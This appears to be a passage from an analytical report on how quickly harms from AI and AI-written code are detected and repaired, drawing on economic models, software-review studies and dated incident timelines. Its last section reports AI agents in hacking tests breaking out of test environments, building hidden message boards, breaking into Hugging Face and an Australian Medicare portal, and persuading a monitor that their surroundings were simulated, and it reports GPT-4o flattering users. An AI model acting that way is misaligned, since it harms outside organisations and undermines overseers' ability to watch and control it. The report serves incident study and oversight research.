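If harm from the first period's use will show after two periods whether or not people keep using the technology, the planner could instead have everyone adopt it, stop for a period, and resume only if no harm has appeared. This avoids the second period's expected loss and brings the total back up to +0.10. A pause after some use can therefore be worthwhile even when a pause before any use would reveal nothing.

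Delay looks especially bad here because a planner with only three periods has little time to benefit from the answer. If the technology could stay in use indefinitely, adopting at once would be worthwhile at µ = 0.45 as long as the harm showed within eight periods. If each period is a year, a disease like those caused by asbestos would appear too late. But that limit assumes a discount factor of 0.9, which makes a benefit ten years away worth only about a third as much as one today. At the 4 per cent discount rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the limit would rise to 23 years.

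A clean record is also less reassuring when harm appears after a fixed delay. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster is as likely to show in the first year as in the twentieth, so µ falls from 20 to about 9 per cent after 19 years without one. If the harm always took 20 years to appear, those 19 years would be no evidence of safety, and µ should still be 20 per cent. Someone who wrongly assumed that the harm could show in any year would grow more confident until the damage appeared.

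Companies may have their own reasons to continue on such weak evidence. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) examine a developer who learns privately about a technology's risks and bears less of the harm than society does. In their worst case, the absence of a disaster keeps the developer just optimistic enough to continue, although a regulator with the same information would stop. A simple tax on research can fail badly because the developer may keep paying it. Koh and Sanguanmoo favour leaving development largely free of intervention up to a fixed limit, and moving that limit only when the regulator's own evidence changes.

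### Limited trials before release

A trial with a small group might reveal the harm without exposing everyone to it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, base a two-stage rule on this idea. A regulator first decides whether a new AI system is safe enough to release at once. If its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, the developer may offer it only to a limited number of users. The regulator then reviews the results and approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The rule resembles staged release in software, but a regulator makes the decision.

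The best size for the trial depends on how quickly information grows with the number of users. In the model, a trial with m users produces an informative result with probability

(m/κ)^α

where κ is the smallest number of users that guarantees one, and α is between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, the first users contribute the most. If α is one half, a trial with a hundredth of κ users has a tenth of the full chance of producing a result. This is why some trial always pays in the model when immediate release doesn't, although Guerreiro and colleagues leave out the fixed cost of running one.

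The table compares different ways of learning in Gans's two-period example, again at µ = 0.45. The comparison is original to this reference and assumes that an informative result removes all uncertainty, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues allow some to remain.

| How people learn whether the technology is harmful | Best share of users in the first period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| They don't learn | None | 0 |
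| The chance of a warning equals the share of users, and adoption is reversible | Everyone | +0.15 |
| The same, but adoption is irreversible | None | 0 |
| The chance of a result is the square root of the share of users, and adoption is reversible | Half | +0.18 |
| A trial with 1% of users always gives the answer | 1% | +0.49 |
| A laboratory test always gives the answer | None | +0.50 |

If a small trial is reliable, it is worth almost as much as a perfect laboratory test, and releasing the technology to everyone to learn about it would be a mistake. But if the chance of detecting harm only equals the share of the population using the technology, a small trial is useless. In Gans's formula, a trial with less than about 39 per cent adoption gives too little reassurance to change the planner's decision, and even one with half the population produces a net loss. So the choice between a limited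 trial and rapid adoption depends largely on how many users it takes to expose the harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues prefer limits on the number of users to taxes because developers and regulators may disagree about the risks. A tax on actual damage does little to deter a developer who expects to cause none. In principle, the regulator could adjust the tax for the developer's optimism, but developers would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A limit on users works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes.

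Their example of such a trial is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. They say that when they first presented their research, many people found it implausible that companies would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. But when the restriction is voluntary, the company still decides how large the trial should be and when it has succeeded. In the paper's model, developers choose larger trials than society would want and release some systems that society would withdraw.

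The model offers little insight into technologies that people can't withdraw. Guerreiro and colleagues handle this case by giving the second period no weight, so the regulator permits systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. But that removes the value of learning. In practice, a company can often end a trial with a thousand users even if it could never recall the product from a billion, and such a trial is especially useful because the later decision to release the product widely is final.

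### What small trials miss

Gans objects that learning outside the market can reveal a technology's direct effects but not its equilibrium effects, which emerge once everyone has adjusted to it. His example is a social media algorithm that looks harmless in the short term but changes people's behaviour more broadly once a company deploys it. A small trial has much the same problem, because most of the people around its users don't change their behaviour.

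For example, if one job applicant in 100 uses AI to write a polished letter, that applicant may have an advantage, and employers notice nothing unusual. If every applicant does it, employers receive many more letters and can no longer tell who is interested in the job. A trial with 1 per cent of applicants would show mainly the advantage. Likewise, if 1 per cent of people use a tool and people meet at random, a harm that arises only when two users deal with each other occurs in only one encounter in 10,000.

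Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm to others increases in proportion to the number of users. If so, people could estimate the effect of full release by scaling up the results of a small trial. They allow for the possibility that only full release guarantees an informative result, but not for harms that are absent in small groups and appear suddenly in large ones.

Small trials can also make a technology look worse than it is. Gans notes that generative AI may at first make it harder to assess students and so discourage them from working, but may later offer them new, personalised ways to learn. A trial that ended after one school term could record only the early disruption, which might lead regulators to delay a useful technology.

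None of this requires a whole country to adopt at once. A trial covering every school and employer in one region would reveal many of the effects that a trial on a scattered 1 per cent of users would miss, and other regions would provide a comparison. Gans recommends smaller steps than his reversible model implies. In a newspaper commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) calls for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, and for ways to make AI adoption more reversible. His caution is sensible because a technology may already be entrenched, as Collingridge described, by the time a harm appears.

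### Which assumption fits which harm

Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption fits harms that people can study without releasing the technology widely. For example, testers can measure how well a model writes malicious code before any customer has it. The assumption also fits a country that waits while others adopt the technology first, because evidence then arrives at a rate that doesn't depend on its own adoption. But Gans warns that if every country hopes to learn from the others, they will together learn too little.

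Gans's assumption fits harms that depend on how people respond to a technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. Anyone who proposes delaying AI because of these harms should be able to say what people would learn during the delay. But some of these effects take years to appear, so rapid adoption would not reveal them as quickly as his two-period model implies.

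| Kind of harm | What reveals it | Approach that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability of the model itself | Tests before release | Hold back until the tests are done |
| A fault that affects individual users | Use by a modest number of people | Limited trial, then wider release |
| A change in how schools, employers or voters behave | Wide use, often for years | Reversible adoption, region by region |
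| A slow disease or a gradual loss of skill | Some use, followed by a long wait | Small early group with long follow-up |
| A catastrophe that nobody can undo | Tests and weaker systems, since the event itself comes too late | No release for the sake of learning |

Slow harms don't fit either model, because they take both use and time to appear. If nobody had worked with asbestos, 40 years of waiting would have produced no evidence from workers, and if everyone had worked with it for five years, they would have seen little of the cancer. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in one model. They point out that a brief period of wide use and a long period of narrow use may, even together, fail to reveal what a long period of wide use would. They propose a speed limit, a cap on how far developers may scale up a technology in each period, which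 the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. They show that this gives the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn.

When use by a small group would reveal a harm, an early trial followed by a long wait can be much better than either rapid adoption or a complete ban. In the three-period example with a late warning, full adoption lost 0.22. If 1 per cent of people used the technology in the first period and everyone then waited for the result, the value would be +0.44. This assumes that people adopt the same technology in the third period that the 1 per cent tried in the first.

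By the time evidence of an AI model's harms arrives, it will probably concern a version that developers have already replaced. Gee and Greenberg described this "latency lacuna" for asbestos, where evidence always concerned an older version of the product, and it may be far worse for AI because developers can replace models within months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how safety knowledge becomes obsolete by assuming that a fixed share of it survives each unit of progress in AI capability. If half survives each unit, an eighth is left after three. Learning later can then be better than learning first, both because less progress remains to make the knowledge obsolete and because stronger models may make safety research more productive. But people who wait for those stronger models have less protection from the hazards that come before them.

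## Whether checking and repair kept up when AI sped up programming

In the economic models of AI adoption, a planner who learns of a harm can act on it at once. Programmers who suspect a fault have to read the code, decide whether anything is wrong, write a fix and get it to users, all of which takes time. Since 2022, AI tools have made writing code much faster. Early tools completed lines as a programmer typed, while newer ones, called coding agents, take a task, edit the code and submit the result. If faster production brings faster correction, then reviewing, repairing and releasing software should have sped up too.

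DORA's surveys gave an early sign that checking and repair had not kept up. In 2024 DORA estimated that a 25 per cent rise in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 per cent lower throughput and 7.2 per cent lower stability, its measure of how rarely releases fail or need unplanned repair. In 2025 greater AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. DORA used a different scale that year, so we can't tell from the two surveys whether the loss of stability was shrinking. Both surveys also rely on what people said about their own teams, as did the older DORA findings on fast releases, but researchers have since obtained records of the work itself.

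### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

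AI probably caused only part of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. But developers chose when to start, and two stricter methods gave much smaller average effects, one of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whatever the cause of the rise, reviewers had many more changes to read.

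The company's number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share on which reviewers wrote comments fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

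Pull requests grew so much that the shares alone don't show how the amount of checking changed. The table multiplies the shares by the growth in pull requests, on the assumption that the starting shares held in early 2025.

| What happened to the pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote comments | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
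| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, so careful human review increased. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

Careful reviews did not get faster either. Before the surge, nine in ten merged pull requests with written human comments went from a developer's first saved edit to the merge within about 63 hours. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall waiting times recovered because more changes skipped this kind of review.

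The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, and the average developer changed 2.4 times as many lines a month. These developers made more changes and larger ones, whereas advocates of frequent releases expect faster teams to make smaller changes.

This would matter less if automated reviewers caught the mistakes that people used to catch, but He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such tools. AI reviewers may also miss errors in AI-written code because similar models can overlook the same mistakes, a danger that Bowkis and colleagues described in alignment research.

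### Whether other projects stopped reviewing

The company may be an extreme case, because it gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools and had a public target to meet. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that people merged had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14 per cent, about the same as for human-written pull requests.

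That result depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40 per cent of agent-written pull requests, the developer who had started the agent was the only person who examined the change. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5 per cent. People check agents' work more than each other's if this counts as independent review, but less if it counts as developers checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell from such records whether human oversight is growing or shrinking.

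A larger commercial comparison suggests that reviewers were overloaded. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, cite figures from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work. Faros AI compared periods of low and high AI adoption among 22,000 developers. In the high periods, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and developers merged 31 per cent more pull requests without any review. Treude and Baltes did not reproduce the figures, and they warn that some code may look unreviewed because developers now review it in conversations with an agent, which leave no record on the pull request.

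Some open-source projects have protected their reviewers by limiting whose code they review. The web browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. These projects keep review from falling behind by turning work away, much as the EPA now keeps unreviewed chemicals off the market. They also lose useful changes that outsiders might have offered.

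### What reverts leave out

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo merged changes, fell slightly. If thinner review had let more faults through, that share should have risen. At the usage level of April 2026, AI adoption was associated with 1.4 times as many reverts per developer but 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. Compared with the usual pattern, developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix rather than a new feature. He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

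The revert rate for AI-written changes may understate how often they fail. The company decided which changes to label as AI-written, and it may have given AI the safer ones. Rapid growth also lowers the measured rate, because reverts come later than the changes they undo. Suppose developers eventually revert 2 of every 100 changes, always after six months, and the number of changes per month doubles from 100 to 200 in that time. The two reverts then appear in a month with 200 new changes, so the measured rate is 1 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

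Revert counts also leave out defects that nobody has noticed, and code that works but is hard to maintain. A revert records an error that someone has found and repaired, so a falling rate could mean that developers made fewer errors or that they looked for them less. Bug-fix figures are just as ambiguous. Bug-fix pull requests grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole, but developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or fixing new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues didn't have the company's bug reports, so they couldn't tell which.

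Kraishan (2026) compared agents with people more directly in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, using 37,623 pull requests from public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Five commercial agents wrote 33,596 of them, and people wrote the other 4,027. Kraishan searched the 90 days after each merge for signs of a revert.

| Author of the change | Merged changes followed | Share with a revert within 90 days |
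|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

The agents' combined revert rate was about 7.7 per cent, well below the human rate. But Codex made three-quarters of the agents' changes, and the combined rate for the other four was about 13 per cent. Agents were also less likely than people to add code with a pattern that often signals a security flaw, such as a password written into the program (2.9 against 4.6 per cent).

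This is reasonable evidence that developers didn't have to undo agents' work unusually often. But the comparison between agents and people isn't fair, because developers choose which tasks to hand over and may keep the hard ones. Kraishan found reverts by searching the descriptions of later changes to the most heavily edited file, which misses faulty code that someone rewrote without saying so. The agents' work also dates from mid-2025, before the company in He and colleagues' study had reached its full pace.

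### Code that becomes harder to follow

Fast programming can leave code that is harder for the next person to understand. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Kästner and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that the projects sped up a great deal, but only for a while. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30 per cent and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, rose by 41 per cent. Both stayed up, and the poorer code slowed later work.

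Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked whether better preparation prevents this. They compared open-source projects whose first AI tool was a coding agent with similar projects that had not adopted one. They then split the adopters by whether their files included instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards or a list of things an agent must never do.

| Change after adopting an agent | No instructions | Instructions |
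|---|---|---|
| Saved batches of edits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Warnings from automated checks | +24.1% | +14.0% |

Complexity rose about half as much in the projects with instructions, but it still rose by more than a quarter. The instructions may not have caused the difference. Fewer than 4 per cent of those projects had instructions before the month in which they adopted the agent, and teams that write instructions may be generally more careful or use better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test. They add that agents may write in a style that raises the complexity score without making the code harder to maintain.

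The study followed the projects for six months after adoption. In those without instructions, complexity showed little sign of coming down again. In a separate sample of company projects, developers never changed 74 per cent of the instruction files after first saving them, though revising the files would be an easy way to stop an agent from repeating a mistake.

If the extra complexity is real, engineers will need longer to find the cause of every later error. It was an assumption of the open-errors model that part of the delay before repair shrinks as people work faster, but more complex code lengthens that part again. The three studies that He took part in (on Cursor, on agents and on the company) share several researchers and a method, so they could also share a flaw.

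### More code, few more releases

An improvement or a fix helps users only once they receive it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches users. They combined public records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on which AI tools they used, and matched each developer with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocompletion to independent agents, made 180 per cent more commits (saved batches of edits). They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases.

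Demirer and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the stages that people still carry out, such as review and release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for human work at the next stage. With equal weights on the two inputs, which is a simplification, that elasticity gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

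where A is the AI-assisted input and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21 per cent. Raising A without limit raises it by only 26 per cent, unless people also do more.

A bottleneck can protect users if reviewers are holding back bad code, but it also makes releases larger. If all the extra commits ended up in releases, each release would contain about 2.2 times as many commits (2.8 / 1.3), and engineers would have more to search when a release failed. The true increase is probably smaller because some commits go into projects that never publish a release.

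Users may also take longer to expose the faults. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months, so the average new app got less use. By the rule of three, an app with half as many sessions a day takes twice as long to expose the same fault. Demirer and colleagues didn't measure quality directly, so they can't say whether the new apps contain more faults.

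### Finding security flaws and fixing them

AI can also speed up the search for errors. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos model to look for security flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and judged 90.6 per cent to be real.

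Repair was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 of the serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic gave three reasons. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some had probably issued patches without announcing them. And many had more reports than they could handle, so some asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found the shortage of patches odd and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details others would need to check its claims.

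Later figures help test the first explanation. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's count of flaws of every severity on 22 May. Anthropic (2026) updated the count on 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
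| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The 90-day window can't account for the whole gap, because by November maintainers had known about the first 1,596 flaws for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, 967 of them (61 per cent) would have remained unpatched. Some may not have needed a patch, because by May Anthropic had, at maintainers' request, passed on 1,129 findings without vetting them. Others may have patches that Anthropic hasn't noticed.

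In May Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can include only patched flaws. If every flaw took two weeks, by Little's law about 300 would be waiting, not 4,458.

A count by the security vendor VulnCheck is less favourable still. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published on 9 November, counts 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Only 15 of those marks had appeared since September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. Dividing 217 by the ledger's total of 37,966 findings wouldn't give a patching rate, because Anthropic says it has disclosed far fewer than that to maintainers. VulnCheck traced 442 flaws in the public catalogue to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited, which suggests the damage so far has been limited.

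OpenSSL, whose encryption software protects much of the web, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70, according to *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, a report from inside the project published in Infosecurity Magazine. Of a little over 400 vulnerability reports in the past 12 months, 43 led to an entry in the public catalogue. The others took much the same expert attention, and sometimes more, because showing that nobody could exploit a weakness can be harder than showing that somebody could.

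Maintainers and the people who report flaws can disagree about what counts as one. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning, although Anthropic puts its overall rate of true findings at 94.2 per cent. Overload has also led some organisations to close channels for reporting errors. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that curl stopped paying for bug reports earlier in 2026. Google stopped taking new submissions to its open-source programme on 1 October, after a surge of invalid reports.

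A finished patch doesn't correct the error for users until they install it. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* describes an IBM and Red Hat report that cites a half-life of 358 days for flaws in the outside components that companies build into their software. If companies fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each day, 84 per cent are still there after 90 days.

Repair has gone much faster where the people who find the flaws own the code. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, and that business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who must first receive and assess a report. Anthropic sells the tool, and its figures don't include how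 many flaws those customers left unfixed. But the figures suggest that the delay comes less from writing a patch than from getting a finding to someone with the time and authority to act on it.

The flaws in the backlog existed before Mythos found them, and finding them makes them easier to fix, so the backlog doesn't mean that software has become less safe. Anthropic expects that models like Mythos will eventually help developers catch flaws before release. Until then, attackers with a comparable model could find the same flaws while maintainers are still working through the reports.

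### Which steps sped up

| Step | What changed |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 180% more commits among users of all the tools (Demirer and colleagues) |
| Automated review | From 19% to 84% of one company's pull requests (He and colleagues) |
| Human review with comments | Up by about two-thirds, while pull requests tripled (He and colleagues) |
| Releasing software | 30% more releases (Demirer and colleagues) |
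| Finding security flaws | More than ten times as fast for several organisations (Anthropic) |
| Patching open-source code | About 15 patches for every 100 newly disclosed flaws (Anthropic) |

The checking and repair steps that a program can carry out alone sped up most. Steps that need somebody who understands the code sped up much less, except where companies repaired their own products. For reviewers and volunteer maintainers, the result was worse than the fixed delay in the open-errors model, because faster code production lengthened their queue.

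The studies can't yet show how much damage has followed. Kraishan looked for repairs within 90 days of a change, He and colleagues looked within two weeks, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tracked complexity for six months. Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 came from a mistake that had been in its code for years. Code that agents wrote in early 2025 was less than two years old in November 2026, so a fault that takes five years to cause trouble could not have appeared in any of these figures. To measure such faults, researchers would have to trace later failures back to the changes that introduced them, including the many that no person read.

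## How quickly faults in AI systems were found and undone

Developers have published dated accounts of several faults in AI systems, so these faults are more clearly documented than those in AI-written code. The table gives four dates for each case. As in Google's definition of repair, a fault ends when its effects stop, even if the cause remains.

| Case | Fault began | Developer noticed | Notice to those affected | Effects ended |
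|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users (OpenAI) | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | by 30 April | 29 April |
| Some Claude requests go to the wrong servers (Anthropic) | 5 August 2025 | late August | 8 September | 18 September |
| Some Claude models choose wrong words (Anthropic) | 25 or 26 August 2025 | by 4 September | 8 September | 12 September |
| Agents enter Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 13 July |
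| An agent enters an Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June 2026 | by 12 August | 10 September | 15 September |
| Models enter three organisations' systems (Anthropic) | April 2026 at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July | 23 July |
| A model enters other outside systems (Anthropic) | January 2026 | August | no date published | 23 July |

In the last two rows, 23 July is the day Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests. Each of those break-ins had ended earlier, after the model had worked for 10 to 34 hours, but another run could have broken in too until the tests stopped. For Medicare, the last date is when officials took the portal offline. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had kept any access.

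### Faults that users could see

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early use for two days and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

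OpenAI had tried the update on a small group first, and the group seemed to like it. The trial missed the fault because OpenAI was judging the update by users' approval, and the fault was that the model tried too hard to please users. A longer trial with the same measure would have been just as reassuring. OpenAI had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the flattery worse. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and relied on the measurements it had.

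The case partly supports the argument for learning through release. Within three days, the public exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed, and Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it. But OpenAI had already received a warning before the launch to 500 million people, and overruled it.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that were hard to detect. From 5 August, one of them sent 0.8 per cent of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers meant for much longer texts. Some users complained, but their complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests. Around then Anthropic opened an investigation, which uncovered all three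 bugs.

The fault became much easier to detect as it affected a larger share of requests. Against a steady background of complaints, the number of requests needed to notice a rise is inversely proportional to the square of the share affected. A twentyfold increase in that share, from 0.8 to 16 per cent, therefore cuts the number needed by a factor of 400. A fault that would take 17 days to notice at the lower rate would take about an hour at the higher one.

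Anthropic gives other reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations, which protects users but makes a fault harder to reproduce. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. One bug had been dormant, like the old mistake in Cloudflare's code, until engineers removed a workaround in August. They had added it in December 2024 for a related problem, and it had been hiding the deeper fault.

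Anthropic made one repair much sooner. Willison quotes a notice that Claude Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August, before Anthropic rolled back a change. Those dates match a bug that put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. That bug remained in Sonnet 4 until 2 September, so Anthropic seems to have removed the same fault from Opus 4.1 five days earlier.

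Anthropic posted a notice about two of the bugs on 8 September. One user titled a response *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025). Anthropic had started deploying the routing fix on 4 September, but the fix did not reach all of the company's own service until 16 September and customers using Claude through Amazon until 18 September.

### Agents that entered outside systems

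The 2026 cases involved AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were working for their developers, mostly in tests of hacking ability, so there were no customers to complain.

Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Dubach reports from the company's timeline that the agents entered its main systems on 11 July and that it cut off their access on 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same event.

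By that count, OpenAI took nine days to notice the problem. But *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and the accompanying technical report show that OpenAI staff had seen parts of it much earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
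| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet by a new route and built a new message board, which staff did not detect at the time |
| 11 July | Agents entered Hugging Face's main systems, again undetected by OpenAI |

The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant the messages between agents were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Counting from 26 May, when agents first got unintended internet access, to 20 July gives 55 days instead of nine. Detection lag, as defined here, ends only when someone able to act recognises the error. At OpenAI, the people who had seen the early signs were not in charge of the response.

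The repair of early July failed because the agents were still trying to complete their tasks, and they found another hole within a day of the tests resuming. An ordinary software bug, by contrast, stays fixed once engineers close the hole. The log that Dubach describes contains 17,613 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, or more than two a minute, day and night.

The Medicare case took longer to find. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past the blocks on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent obtained some non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. OpenAI identified the case in a review it started after the Hugging Face attack.

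Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from documents the Australian government released on 23 November. Counting by Australian dates, 88 days passed between the break-in and the portal's removal from the internet. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to tell the government. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline within five days of the email's arrival.

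Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". In September, a government staffer cited news reports that OpenAI now planned to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The Medicare notice had taken about 20 business days.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its old records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public about Hugging Face. Some of Anthropic's test machines had been connected to the internet, though the company had believed they were cut off. By 24 July it had found six runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had entered an organisation's real systems. Three organisations were affected, and Anthropic notified them on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed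 the intrusions.

The evidence had been available for about three months before anyone looked for it, and finding it took a day. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling works well for common faults, but only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1 per cent would have had a 6 per cent chance of including any of them, and a sample of 10 per cent would have had a 47 per cent chance.

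In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found some it had overlooked in its full search. They included a break-in from January, at least six months earlier. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

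People could not have done this review soon enough to be useful, since checking 9.2 million records at a minute each would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work. AI can therefore speed up checking as well as production, as the optimists expect, but it can also be fooled. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the case Anthropic considers most worrying, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

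### Why discovery was fast or slow

Visibility explains much of the difference. Hundreds of millions of people could see GPT-4o's flattery, whereas the evidence of most of the break-ins was in records that nobody was reading. Plenty of users noticed Anthropic's routing bug too, but that was not enough, because the company couldn't separate their reports from ordinary complaints or connect them to a particular change.

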